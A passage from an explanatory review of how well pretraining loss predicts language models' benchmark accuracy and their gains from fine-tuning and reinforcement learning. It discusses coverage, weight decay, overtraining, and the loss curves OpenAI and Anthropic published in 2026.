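In these results, scores rose gradually once they began to rise, but the start of the rise would still have been hard to forecast. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on the four hard tasks. A forecaster with only those scores could not have told where improvement would begin, or whether it would come at all. The threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to models with a different tokenizer or training text, because it depends on both. Du and colleagues also do not claim that there must be further thresholds.

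### Why the wrong options matter

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) show in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that accuracy on multiple-choice tests depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, each has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the right answer is 0.92 nats in both cases.

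A larger model can even get a question wrong that a smaller model gets right, despite having a lower loss on the right answer. Suppose the smaller model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, with most of its probability on text other than the options. The larger model has learned what kind of answer belongs there, so it gives the same two options 0.30 and 0.40. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.9 to 1.2 nats, but the larger model chooses the wrong option.

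Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five families of models and twelve tests. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and the computing power used to train them. On ARC-Challenge, a test of difficult school science questions, they first scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. About 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. When they divided this probability by the total for all the available options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Scoring answers only as right or wrong lowered that share further.

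Using the Brier score did not restore predictability. It is smoother than accuracy, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so smoothness alone does not make a metric predictable. Averaging over many questions doesn't fully solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the model's answer changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the right one, so the shifts don't simply cancel.

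In principle, a forecaster could also predict the probability of every wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to rise with that of the right option. But among questions where the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude, so it isn't clear that anyone could extrapolate them accurately.

### Predicting accuracy in two steps

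Most forecasters accept some of this noise and predict accuracy in two steps. They first predict loss from model size and the amount of training data, then convert that loss into accuracy with a curve fitted to smaller models.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used the loss on the correct answers to the test, which they call task loss. Their "ladder" consisted of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained for four different lengths of time. They fitted task loss with the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for pretraining loss, and accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

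accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L is the task loss, and the other four parameters come from the fit. When the loss is high, the curve is flat at the accuracy expected from guessing. It is steepest at L₀ and flattens again as accuracy approaches its ceiling.

The team used the ladder to predict the scores of two much larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took about 1% of the computing power needed to train these two. On eight tests, the predictions were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model. On four of the tests, they were within 2 points for both models. The table gives the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model as percentages of the true values. The middle column shows what the error would have been if the curve had used the true task loss.

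| Test | Error in task loss | Error in accuracy, given the true task loss | Error in accuracy, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

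The errors in the two steps added up on ARC-Challenge but partly cancelled out on Social IQa, so the accuracy of the final Social IQa prediction overstates how well the method works.

The effect of an error in predicted loss also depends on the model's position on the S-shaped curve. Suppose accuracy climbs from 25% to 100% as the loss falls, with a steepness k of magnitude 10. An error of 0.02 in the predicted loss then shifts the predicted accuracy by nearly 4 points in the middle of the climb, but by only 0.7 points when 95% of the climb is complete. If all the small models are still at the level of guessing, a curve fitted to their results can't show where the climb occurs.

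The tests that were hard to predict tended to be noisy. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of the largest of their small models varied over its last ten saved copies. Across ten tests, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in converting loss to accuracy. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so chance affects its scores more. An evaluator can check for such noise before the large model is trained.

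Neither general loss nor task loss predicted accuracy better in every case. General loss on C4 web text predicted the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge with an error of 1.4%, far better than task loss did. For the larger target model on MMLU, the error was 5.0% with C4 loss and 0.7% with task loss. Bhagia and colleagues think C4 may have happened to resemble some of the tests, and they recommend task loss for new ones. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and data, without using loss, gave average errors of more than 30 points. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), however, accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers control the conditions, so predicting loss first may not always be necessary.

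### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, went straight from general loss to the average over many tests. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tests, followed

average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where L is the loss on C4 text and the three other numbers come from the fit. They then predicted the results of models with 6.9 billion parameters, using only a twentieth of the compute. The figures below are the prediction errors, as a percentage of the true share of wrong answers.

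| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The predictions are very accurate for averages across tests but very poor for some individual tests. Individual tests deviate from the fitted curve in different directions, so averaging cancels much of the error. This doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model can do one particular task.

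The 0.05% error was also partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest of the small models out of the fit, the error for RedPajama rose to 10.6%. Their prediction for a second model, which was smaller but trained on far more text, was off by 3.6%. Loss was much easier to predict. The team predicted it within 0.7% for both models, and for the second they needed only one three-hundredth of the compute.

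HellaSwag was among the easiest tests for Bhagia and colleagues but the hardest in this table. The percentages aren't directly comparable, since one set refers to right answers and the other to wrong ones, but the gap is too large for that to fully explain it. Bhagia and colleagues used loss on the test's own answers and about 19 times as much compute for their small models, and either could have caused the difference.

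### How often the fits work

Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tests because even a small model did clearly better than guessing on each of them. They had results for 46 tests in all, and Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed the full set in 2025. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five kinds.

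| Kind of scaling | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves, but with so much scatter that the trend is a poor guide |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then rises quickly, as on an S-shaped curve |

Some of these failures matter more than others. A breakthrough is compatible with the S-shaped curve that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, provided some of the small models have reached the part where the curve rises. A trendless test may be too hard for models of this size. An inverse trend is the worst case, because someone who relied on the loss would expect performance to improve when it actually declines.

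The 39% share therefore describes a particular collection of tests and models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, not the chance that loss will predict some ability of a much larger model. But most of the tests were well known, and the researchers who trained the models hadn't set out to find failures, so irregular scaling is clearly not rare.

Even a clean trend may not survive a change in the way researchers run the test. The same paper compared these results with those of another team, which had used several of the same collections of text and ten of the same tests. Three tests behaved differently:

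- On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one set of results and followed a clean curve in the other. The two teams had offered the models different numbers of answer choices.
- On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, one set showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. With the wider range in the other set, a trend appeared.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both sets, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

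The teams also differed in their prompts, the number of worked examples they gave and the design of their models. One version of the testing software listed wrong answers as correct for Social IQa, so Lourie and colleagues excluded that test from their analysis. The choice of text for measuring loss can also change the result, as the reversal on CoQA showed.

Lourie and colleagues say these conclusions apply to current practice and might change with better methods. *Small-Scale Experiments*, their 2026 paper, identifies one such improvement, which is to tune small models more thoroughly. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. With 16 combinations of settings at each model size, the team couldn't see a scaling law for loss in models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 64 it was visible, and with 256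 it was accurate. Some of the scatter in earlier plots of accuracy may therefore come from badly tuned small models. Extrapolating is still difficult with careful tuning, because small errors build up the further one extrapolates.

### Letting a model learn the curves

If no single formula fits every task, one can train a neural network to recognise the different patterns. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, using public records of 144 training runs that covered six model sizes and 24 collections of text. For each of 66 tests, the network uses a model's accuracy so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text to predict how that accuracy will change.

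The team evaluated it on unseen runs, using the first 20% of each run to predict the rest. For comparison, they fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve for each test to predict accuracy from average loss.

| | Logistic curve | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on 66 tests | 3.56 points | 1.99 points |
| Average error on HellaSwag | 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Average error on MMLU | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |
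| Average error on BoolQ | 6.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Correctly picks the better of two runs | 63.7% | 76.6% |

The logistic curve did worse despite a large advantage. Hu and colleagues gave it the true average loss at each later point in the run, so all its errors came from converting loss into accuracy. These errors were about four times as large on model families unlike those in the training records as on new runs of familiar models.

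A version of the network given only past accuracies, with no losses, achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve. Adding the probabilities of individual tokens supplied the other 10%. Replacing those probabilities with the average loss was no better than providing no loss, so the token probabilities contained some information about future scores that averaging removed.

This is strong evidence against relying on average loss when a record of test scores exists. It is less informative about forecasts made before training, when there are no scores and a developer may have only a forecast of the loss. The network also ranks two runs in the wrong order almost a quarter of the time, and BoolQ remains hard to predict. Its uncertainty estimates are roughly right, though, as its 80% prediction intervals contained 77.6% of the true accuracies.

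In all 66 tests, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. Hu and colleagues warn that performance may develop differently on tasks where the model writes its own answer. The largest model in their experiments had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people now use for long tasks.

### What makes a task predictable

The most important condition is still that the models being compared learned from the same text. When they did, better training usually lowers loss both on general text and on correct answers to benchmark questions. For example, in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models of three sizes repeatedly on the same data, and a set of changes that lowered their loss on general text also lowered their loss on the correct answers to HellaSwag.

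The smaller models also need to score above chance. Their scores then show where accuracy starts to rise and how steeply, whereas scores stuck at 25%, the chance level on four-option questions, are compatible with almost any score for larger models. A wide range of losses among the smaller models helps for the same reason. The test should have thousands of questions and give similar results from one checkpoint to the next.

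Finally, loss is a better guide to task success when it is measured on the task's own answers and each answer needs only one or a few correct decisions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that this kind of loss requires a closed set of answers, and that it may still not track the performance people care about.

MMLU meets these conditions once models are large enough to do better than chance, and Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores on it to within about 1%. A programming task that takes a day meets hardly any of them. Many different programs would be acceptable, so there is no single right answer on which to measure the loss. Success takes hundreds of decisions and depends heavily on whether the model notices its own mistakes. Smaller models may not complete any such tasks. A forecaster would learn more from the share of shorter programming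 tasks that current models complete, and from how quickly that share drops as the tasks get longer.

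## Why base models with equal loss differ after further training

Few people use a base model directly, and two base models with the same loss can have quite different abilities after post-training. One may almost never produce a good answer to some kinds of question, which leaves reinforcement learning with little to reward. Or the two may make nearly the same predictions but respond differently to fine-tuning because their weights differ.

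### Learning from sampled answers

Suppose a model solves a programming problem in only one attempt out of 50. If the problem comes with tests that check whether a program works, that may be good enough. In Best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a checker picks the best one. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is correct is

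1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.02 and N = 50, this is 64%.

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In a common version of the method, training makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each answer has a probability p of being correct, a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer 81% of the time when p is 0.1, 15% of the time when p is 0.01, and about once in 600 groups when p is 0.0001.

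So both methods need some of the sampled answers to be good. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems by applying reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, so testing the base model, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning, may show whether that training is worth doing.

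### The mean and the tail

Pretraining loss contains some information about how often good answers turn up, but Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that it is the wrong summary. They propose the coverage profile instead. To compute it, one draws a question and an answer from the data distribution, and compares the answer's true probability with the probability the model gives it:

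coverage failure at N = chance that (true probability ÷ model's probability) ≥ N

The coverage profile is this failure rate for every N, so lower is better. Roughly, an answer counts as a failure at N = 100 if the model produces it less than a hundredth as often as it should, so 100 samples may not be enough to find it.

Taking logarithms turns the condition into ln(true probability ÷ model's probability) ≥ ln N. The mean of this log ratio is the KL divergence, which is the excess loss added up over the whole answer. Coverage failure is the share of answers whose log ratio is at least ln N. Two models with equal loss on the same text have the same mean log ratio, but this share can be very different.

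For example, suppose every problem has exactly one right solution, and the text always gives it. Model G gives the right solution a probability of 0.1 on every problem. Model H gives it 0.8 on four problems out of five and 1 in 40,000 on the fifth. G's log ratio is 2.30 on every problem. H's is 0.22 on four problems out of five and 10.6 on the fifth, so its average is also 2.30.

| | Model G | Model H |
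|---|---|---|
| Excess loss per solution (nats) | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Coverage failure at N = 5 | 100% | 20% |
| Coverage failure at N = 100 | 0% | 20% |
| Problems solved with 5 samples | 41% | 80% |
| Problems solved with 100 samples | Over 99.9% | 80% |

H is the better choice when only a few samples can be drawn, and G is better with 100. Reinforcement learning could probably bring G close to solving every problem. H would almost never produce a correct solution to the harder problems, so it would stay near 80% unless what it learned on the easier ones carried over.

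Chen and colleagues prove that coverage determines how well Best-of-N works. Their first result compares the model with any reference answerer, such as an expert. If the model assigns 98% of the expert's answers more than a tenth of the probability that the expert does, 93 samples are enough to bring its success rate within 3 percentage points of the expert's.

The second result is that Best-of-N needs good coverage to succeed on every possible task. If the correct answers to a task are exactly those to which the model gives at most 1/(2N) of the expert's probability, the model finds a correct answer in N samples at most half as often as the expert does in one. Such a task may not be one that anybody cares about. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has yet established the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed.

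Good coverage of the training text helps only if the text contains good answers. If one in ten of the text's answers to a question is correct, and the model fails to cover 1% of all the answers, that 1% could consist entirely of correct ones. The model would then miss a tenth of the correct answers, so its failure rate on the task can be ten times its failure rate on the text.

### From excess loss to a sampling budget

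Low excess loss does guarantee some coverage, because a distribution with a small mean can't have too large a tail. The log ratio can be negative, so the proof needs one adjustment. Write r for the true probability divided by the model's probability. When answers come from the true distribution, the average of 1/r is at most 1, so the average of

ln r − 1 + 1/r

is at most the KL divergence. This quantity is never negative, and it grows as r rises above 1. If a share c of answers has r ≥ N, its average must be at least c(ln N − 1 + 1/N). Dropping the small 1/N term gives, for any N above e,

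coverage failure at N ≤ KL divergence ÷ ln(N/e)

One can turn this around to ask how many samples are enough. For a failure rate of at most ε, and leaving out constant factors, the answer is

N ≈ exp(KL divergence ÷ ε)

The divergence here is for the whole answer, so it grows with the answer's length. The table assumes an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token and a target failure rate of 10%.

| Length of answer | Excess loss on the whole answer | Samples that the bound asks for |
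|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.1 nats | 3 |
| 100 tokens | 1 nat | 22,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 nats | 3 × 10⁴³ |

Doubling an answer's length squares the number of samples the bound gives. At the rough estimate of 0.07 nats per token for DeepSeek's base model, the bound is about 10³⁰ samples for even a 100-token answer. Models solve problems with much longer answers in a few attempts, so the bound is useless for forecasting at these lengths.

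Chen and colleagues show that some pairs of distributions come close to equality, so the inequality itself isn't needlessly loose. But it uses only the mean log ratio, which a few answers with enormous log ratios can dominate. It also treats every wording of an answer as a separate outcome, although many different solutions may be acceptable. Coverage of final answers is never worse than coverage of full solutions and can be much better.

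### A coin that never landed heads

Chen and colleagues use a biased coin to show that coverage can be good even when excess loss is infinite. Suppose the coin lands heads once in 1,000 flips, and a model estimates the chance of heads as the share of heads in its training data. With 500 flips, the data has a 61% chance of containing no heads. The model then gives heads a probability of zero, so its excess loss is infinite.

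But the model is wrong only about heads, so its coverage failure is 0.1% for every large N. Selten described this mistake as unforgivable under the log score, but here it affects one flip in a thousand. With 20,000 flips, the model's estimate is more than half the true value about 99% of the time, and in those cases coverage failure is zero even at N = 2. In general, the failure rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of flips, whether or not the loss is finite.

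Text contains many obscure facts and rare styles that a model may have had no chance to learn. Each gap can add a very large penalty to the mean loss, but it adds only the frequency of that fact or style to the coverage failure, however large the penalty is.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues showed this with longer answers by training small Transformers to find paths through networks of 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the networks there was only one valid path, which the models learned to find. In another 5%, the models had to make a choice in half of the layers, following a rule too hard to learn from the available data. As the paths got longer, the final KL divergence grew in proportion, mostly because of the networks with the hard rule. Coverage failure did not grow, since those networks remained 5% of the total.

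### Why next-token training helps coverage

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* extends the coin example to general models. It concerns the model with the lowest loss on n training examples. Up to constant factors, and with high probability,

coverage failure at N ≤ A ÷ ln N + B

A is the usual statistical error from fitting a model of a given complexity to n examples. B accounts for outcomes so rare that the data may not contain them, like heads in the coin example. Both terms shrink as n grows, and A also shrinks as the number of samples increases. Neither contains the explicit factor for answer length that appears in comparable bounds on KL divergence. Chen and colleagues describe this as coverage generalising faster than cross-entropy.

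Training selects the model with the lowest training loss, and that model can't have poor coverage because the logarithm heavily penalises small probabilities. Suppose a model gives 5% of the training answers less than a thousandth of their true probability. Its loss on each of those answers is at least 6.9 nats higher than the true distribution's, which adds at least 0.35 nats to its average loss over all the answers. To have the lowest training loss, the model would have to make up the difference on the other 95%. It can't make up much, because probabilities have to add up to 1 and the true ones already give close to the lowest possible loss on a large dataset.

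This partly vindicates next-token training, because minimising loss also improves coverage. Coverage may become good long before the excess loss on whole answers is small, in which case the loss figure is a poor measure of coverage.

But the theorem relies on the demanding assumptions that one of the candidate models matches the true distribution exactly and that training finds the lowest loss. For a simplified kind of language model, Chen and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example, can bring back the dependence on length. Limiting the size of each adjustment removes that dependence. They suspect that Adam, a training method that limits its adjustments in a similar way, has the same advantage, but they haven't proved it.

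### When a lower loss makes coverage worse

Another path experiment shows what can happen when a model can't match the data. Each network had eight intermediate layers of four nodes, and in two of the layers the model had to choose between an even-numbered and an odd-numbered node. In 90% of the networks, the correct path followed one rule for these choices, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. Each network contained a clue to which rule applied, but the clue was too complicated for the model to learn at this stage.

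Chen and colleagues trained a small Transformer on a more even mixture of networks, then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture. KL divergence fell throughout the fine-tuning. Coverage improved at first, while the model was learning both rules, then got worse as the model came to favour the more common rule.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of network apart and splits its probability between the two paths the rules would give.

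| | Even split | 90% on the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss per path (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Correct with one sample | 50% | 82% |
| Correct with the best of 8 samples | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The 90/10 split is the best possible forecast for a model that can't distinguish the networks, and it is clearly better for someone who takes one sample. The even split has twice the excess loss, but it is better for someone who takes eight samples and can check them.

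In the experiment, KL divergence and coverage predicted the success rate about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was large. Chen and colleagues designed the task to produce this conflict, so it doesn't show how often the conflict arises in practice, but they cite earlier experiments in which success over many samples also got worse as training went on.

Nobody can measure coverage directly on ordinary text because the true probabilities are unknown, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints. For each pair, they count the real answers to which the first checkpoint assigns at least N times the probability that the second does. They then select the checkpoint whose worst result against any rival is best. On the path task, this method chose better checkpoints for repeated sampling than picking the one with the lowest KL divergence.

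### Chess models trained with the same recipe

When models learn from the same data by the same method, loss can predict their performance after reinforcement learning very well. Shen, Li and colleagues showed this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) using chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct.

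For models of four sizes, pretrained for many different lengths, the team fitted a line to the share of puzzles solved in one attempt as reinforcement learning went on. They used these lines to compare the models' performance at equal amounts of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss was a better guide to performance after extensive reinforcement learning than before it, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at the smallest amount and −0.99 at 10,000 times that amount.

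Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Checkpoints with lower loss solved more problems after reinforcement learning. This evidence is weaker because all the checkpoints came from one training run, and those with lower loss had also been trained on more text.

Even in chess, models with the same loss may improve at different rates during reinforcement learning. The rate depended mainly on the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and less on model size. A small model trained for a long time can have the same loss as a larger one trained briefly, but the two may not improve equally fast. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute best spent on reinforcement learning also rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A developer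 following this pattern would stop pretraining before reaching the lowest loss its compute budget allowed.

Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly. More pretraining often raised the 16-attempt share more than spending the same compute on reinforcement learning did. This is what one would expect if the range of puzzles a model can solve comes from pretraining, and reinforcement learning mostly increases how often the model gives good answers it could already produce.

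On easy puzzles, further training mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Sampling can still produce moves this rare. A move with a probability of 4% appears in almost half of all groups of 16 attempts.

### Equal predictions, different weights

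Coverage depends only on a model's probabilities, so it can't explain differences between models with the same probabilities. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found such differences in models trained on artificial text to fill in a missing word rather than predict the next one. They generated the text themselves, so they knew the true probabilities and could train models until the loss was almost as low as possible.

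After pretraining, the team froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal features. On three kinds of artificial text, classifiers built on larger models (up to 730 million parameters) outperformed those built on smaller models with almost the same loss, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0%. The team also trained a 235-million-parameter model with an extra objective meant to impair later learning without raising the loss. The table compares it with an ordinary model on two tasks that involve identifying the grammatical structure of a sentence. The last row shows a classifier that used the true probabilities as its features.

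| | Pretraining loss | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil later learning | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Exact true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The exact probabilities give the worst results even though they have the lowest possible loss, so ordinary training must have given the model useful features that its predictions don't contain.

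The difference correlated with flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. On a third task, the ordinary model scored 55.7% and the spoiled one 50.2%, and the spoiled model had more than twice the curvature on one measure, meaning it was less flat. Liu and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the randomness in ordinary training pushes a model towards flatter solutions once the loss has stopped falling. Real language models are still some way from the lowest possible loss, so the work shows that models with equal loss can differ in this way, but not how large the differences are in practice.

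### Weight decay

More recently, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with ordinary text by varying weight decay, a setting that every developer has to choose. Weight decay shrinks all of a model's weights by a tiny fraction at each training step, and its strength is usually 0.1. The study varied this strength in models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and safety. The table gives the best strength for pretraining loss and the best for average performance on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

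| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best for loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the setting with the lowest loss did not produce the best final model. The conflict was greatest for the OLMo-2 model with the longer training. Its loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but both versions with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Under the 2020 scaling law, an increase in loss from 2.609 to 2.706 would be equivalent to cutting compute by slightly more than half.

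Before fine-tuning, the third version averaged 56% accuracy on five common-sense and science tests, against 61% for the version with the lowest loss. So the loss correctly indicated which base model was better on those tests, but not which one would learn more from further training.

Higher weight decay still helped when Han and colleagues changed other settings, including the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. They offer several possible explanations, such as better-organised internal features and less overfitting to the training text, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. They also found that models with lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning, though this is uncertain because each group contained at most 10 models and leaving one out could change the correlation a great deal. For very large models trained for a long time, they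 think a markedly lower loss may matter more than the ability to adapt.

### Pretraining for too long

Training a small model on far more text than usual lowers its loss, and the model needs less compute to run than a larger one of similar ability. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that this extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving until its pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the final checkpoint did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on the ARC science questions than a checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens. Overall, it did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

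The team found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The larger model may not have trained long enough for the decline to appear, since it had seen about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller one. Both figures are far above the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest for the lowest loss at a given amount of compute.

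To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time, then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. At first, the benefits of extra training outweighed this fragility, but eventually the loss after adding noise began to rise. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. A lower learning rate reduced the damage, but the model then sometimes learned less from fine-tuning. Even with the best learning rate for each task, longer pretraining eventually worsened predictions of ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks, and worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself for two.

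Reinforcement learning may do less damage than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered scores on six general tests by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

The cause may be the falling learning rate rather than the length of training. Developers usually lower the rate as pretraining goes on, so OLMo-1B's later checkpoints had also trained at lower rates. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examined checkpoints from five language models and found that they became sharper (less flat) during pretraining, which it traces to the falling learning rate. Developers lower the rate to reduce the final loss, so part of the drop near the end of a loss curve may come from a step that also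 makes the model harder to fine-tune.

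## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves show

Most experiments on further training used small models. The main evidence for the strongest models is the pair of loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026, because anyone can compare them with the same models' test scores.

### Two curves on different scales

Pachocki released OpenAI's loss curve on November 22, 2026. It covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and measures how well each base model predicts the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Kaplan released Anthropic's curve on December 4. It goes back to Claude 1 in March 2023 and uses Anthropic's own code. The individual losses below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, which reported them from the two companies' charts.

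OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased one. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the actual next token therefore rose from about 40% to 48%. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model, so the same probability rose from 73% to 80%.

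Anthropic's lower loss doesn't mean that Claude models predict code better. The two samples contain different code, and some code is much more repetitive than other code. The companies also use different tokenizers. Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss on each token, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Tokenizers alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because Anthropic's would have to cut the same code into more than three times as many tokens to lower the loss from 0.761 to 0.237.

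oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Even slopes need care, because a tokenizer that produces twice as many tokens halves the change in loss per token for the same improvement. It is safer to compare each company's recent rate of progress with its own earlier rate.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

The table shows the losses alongside two capability indices. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the last column gives Epoch AI's public scores, rounded to one decimal place.

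| Model | Loss on its developer's code | AECI | Epoch's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The two indices differ by at most two points for all seven models, so the mismatches with loss don't come from a peculiarity of Anthropic's tests.

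From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by only 0.002 nats while AECI rose by 22 points. Epoch's index rose by 18 points, about three years of progress at the earlier pace of 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to work through a problem in writing before answering. GPT-4o and o1 have equal losses, which suggests that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model or a very similar one. If so, everything that made o1 better happened after the base model was trained, so the base model's loss couldn't have shown the improvement.

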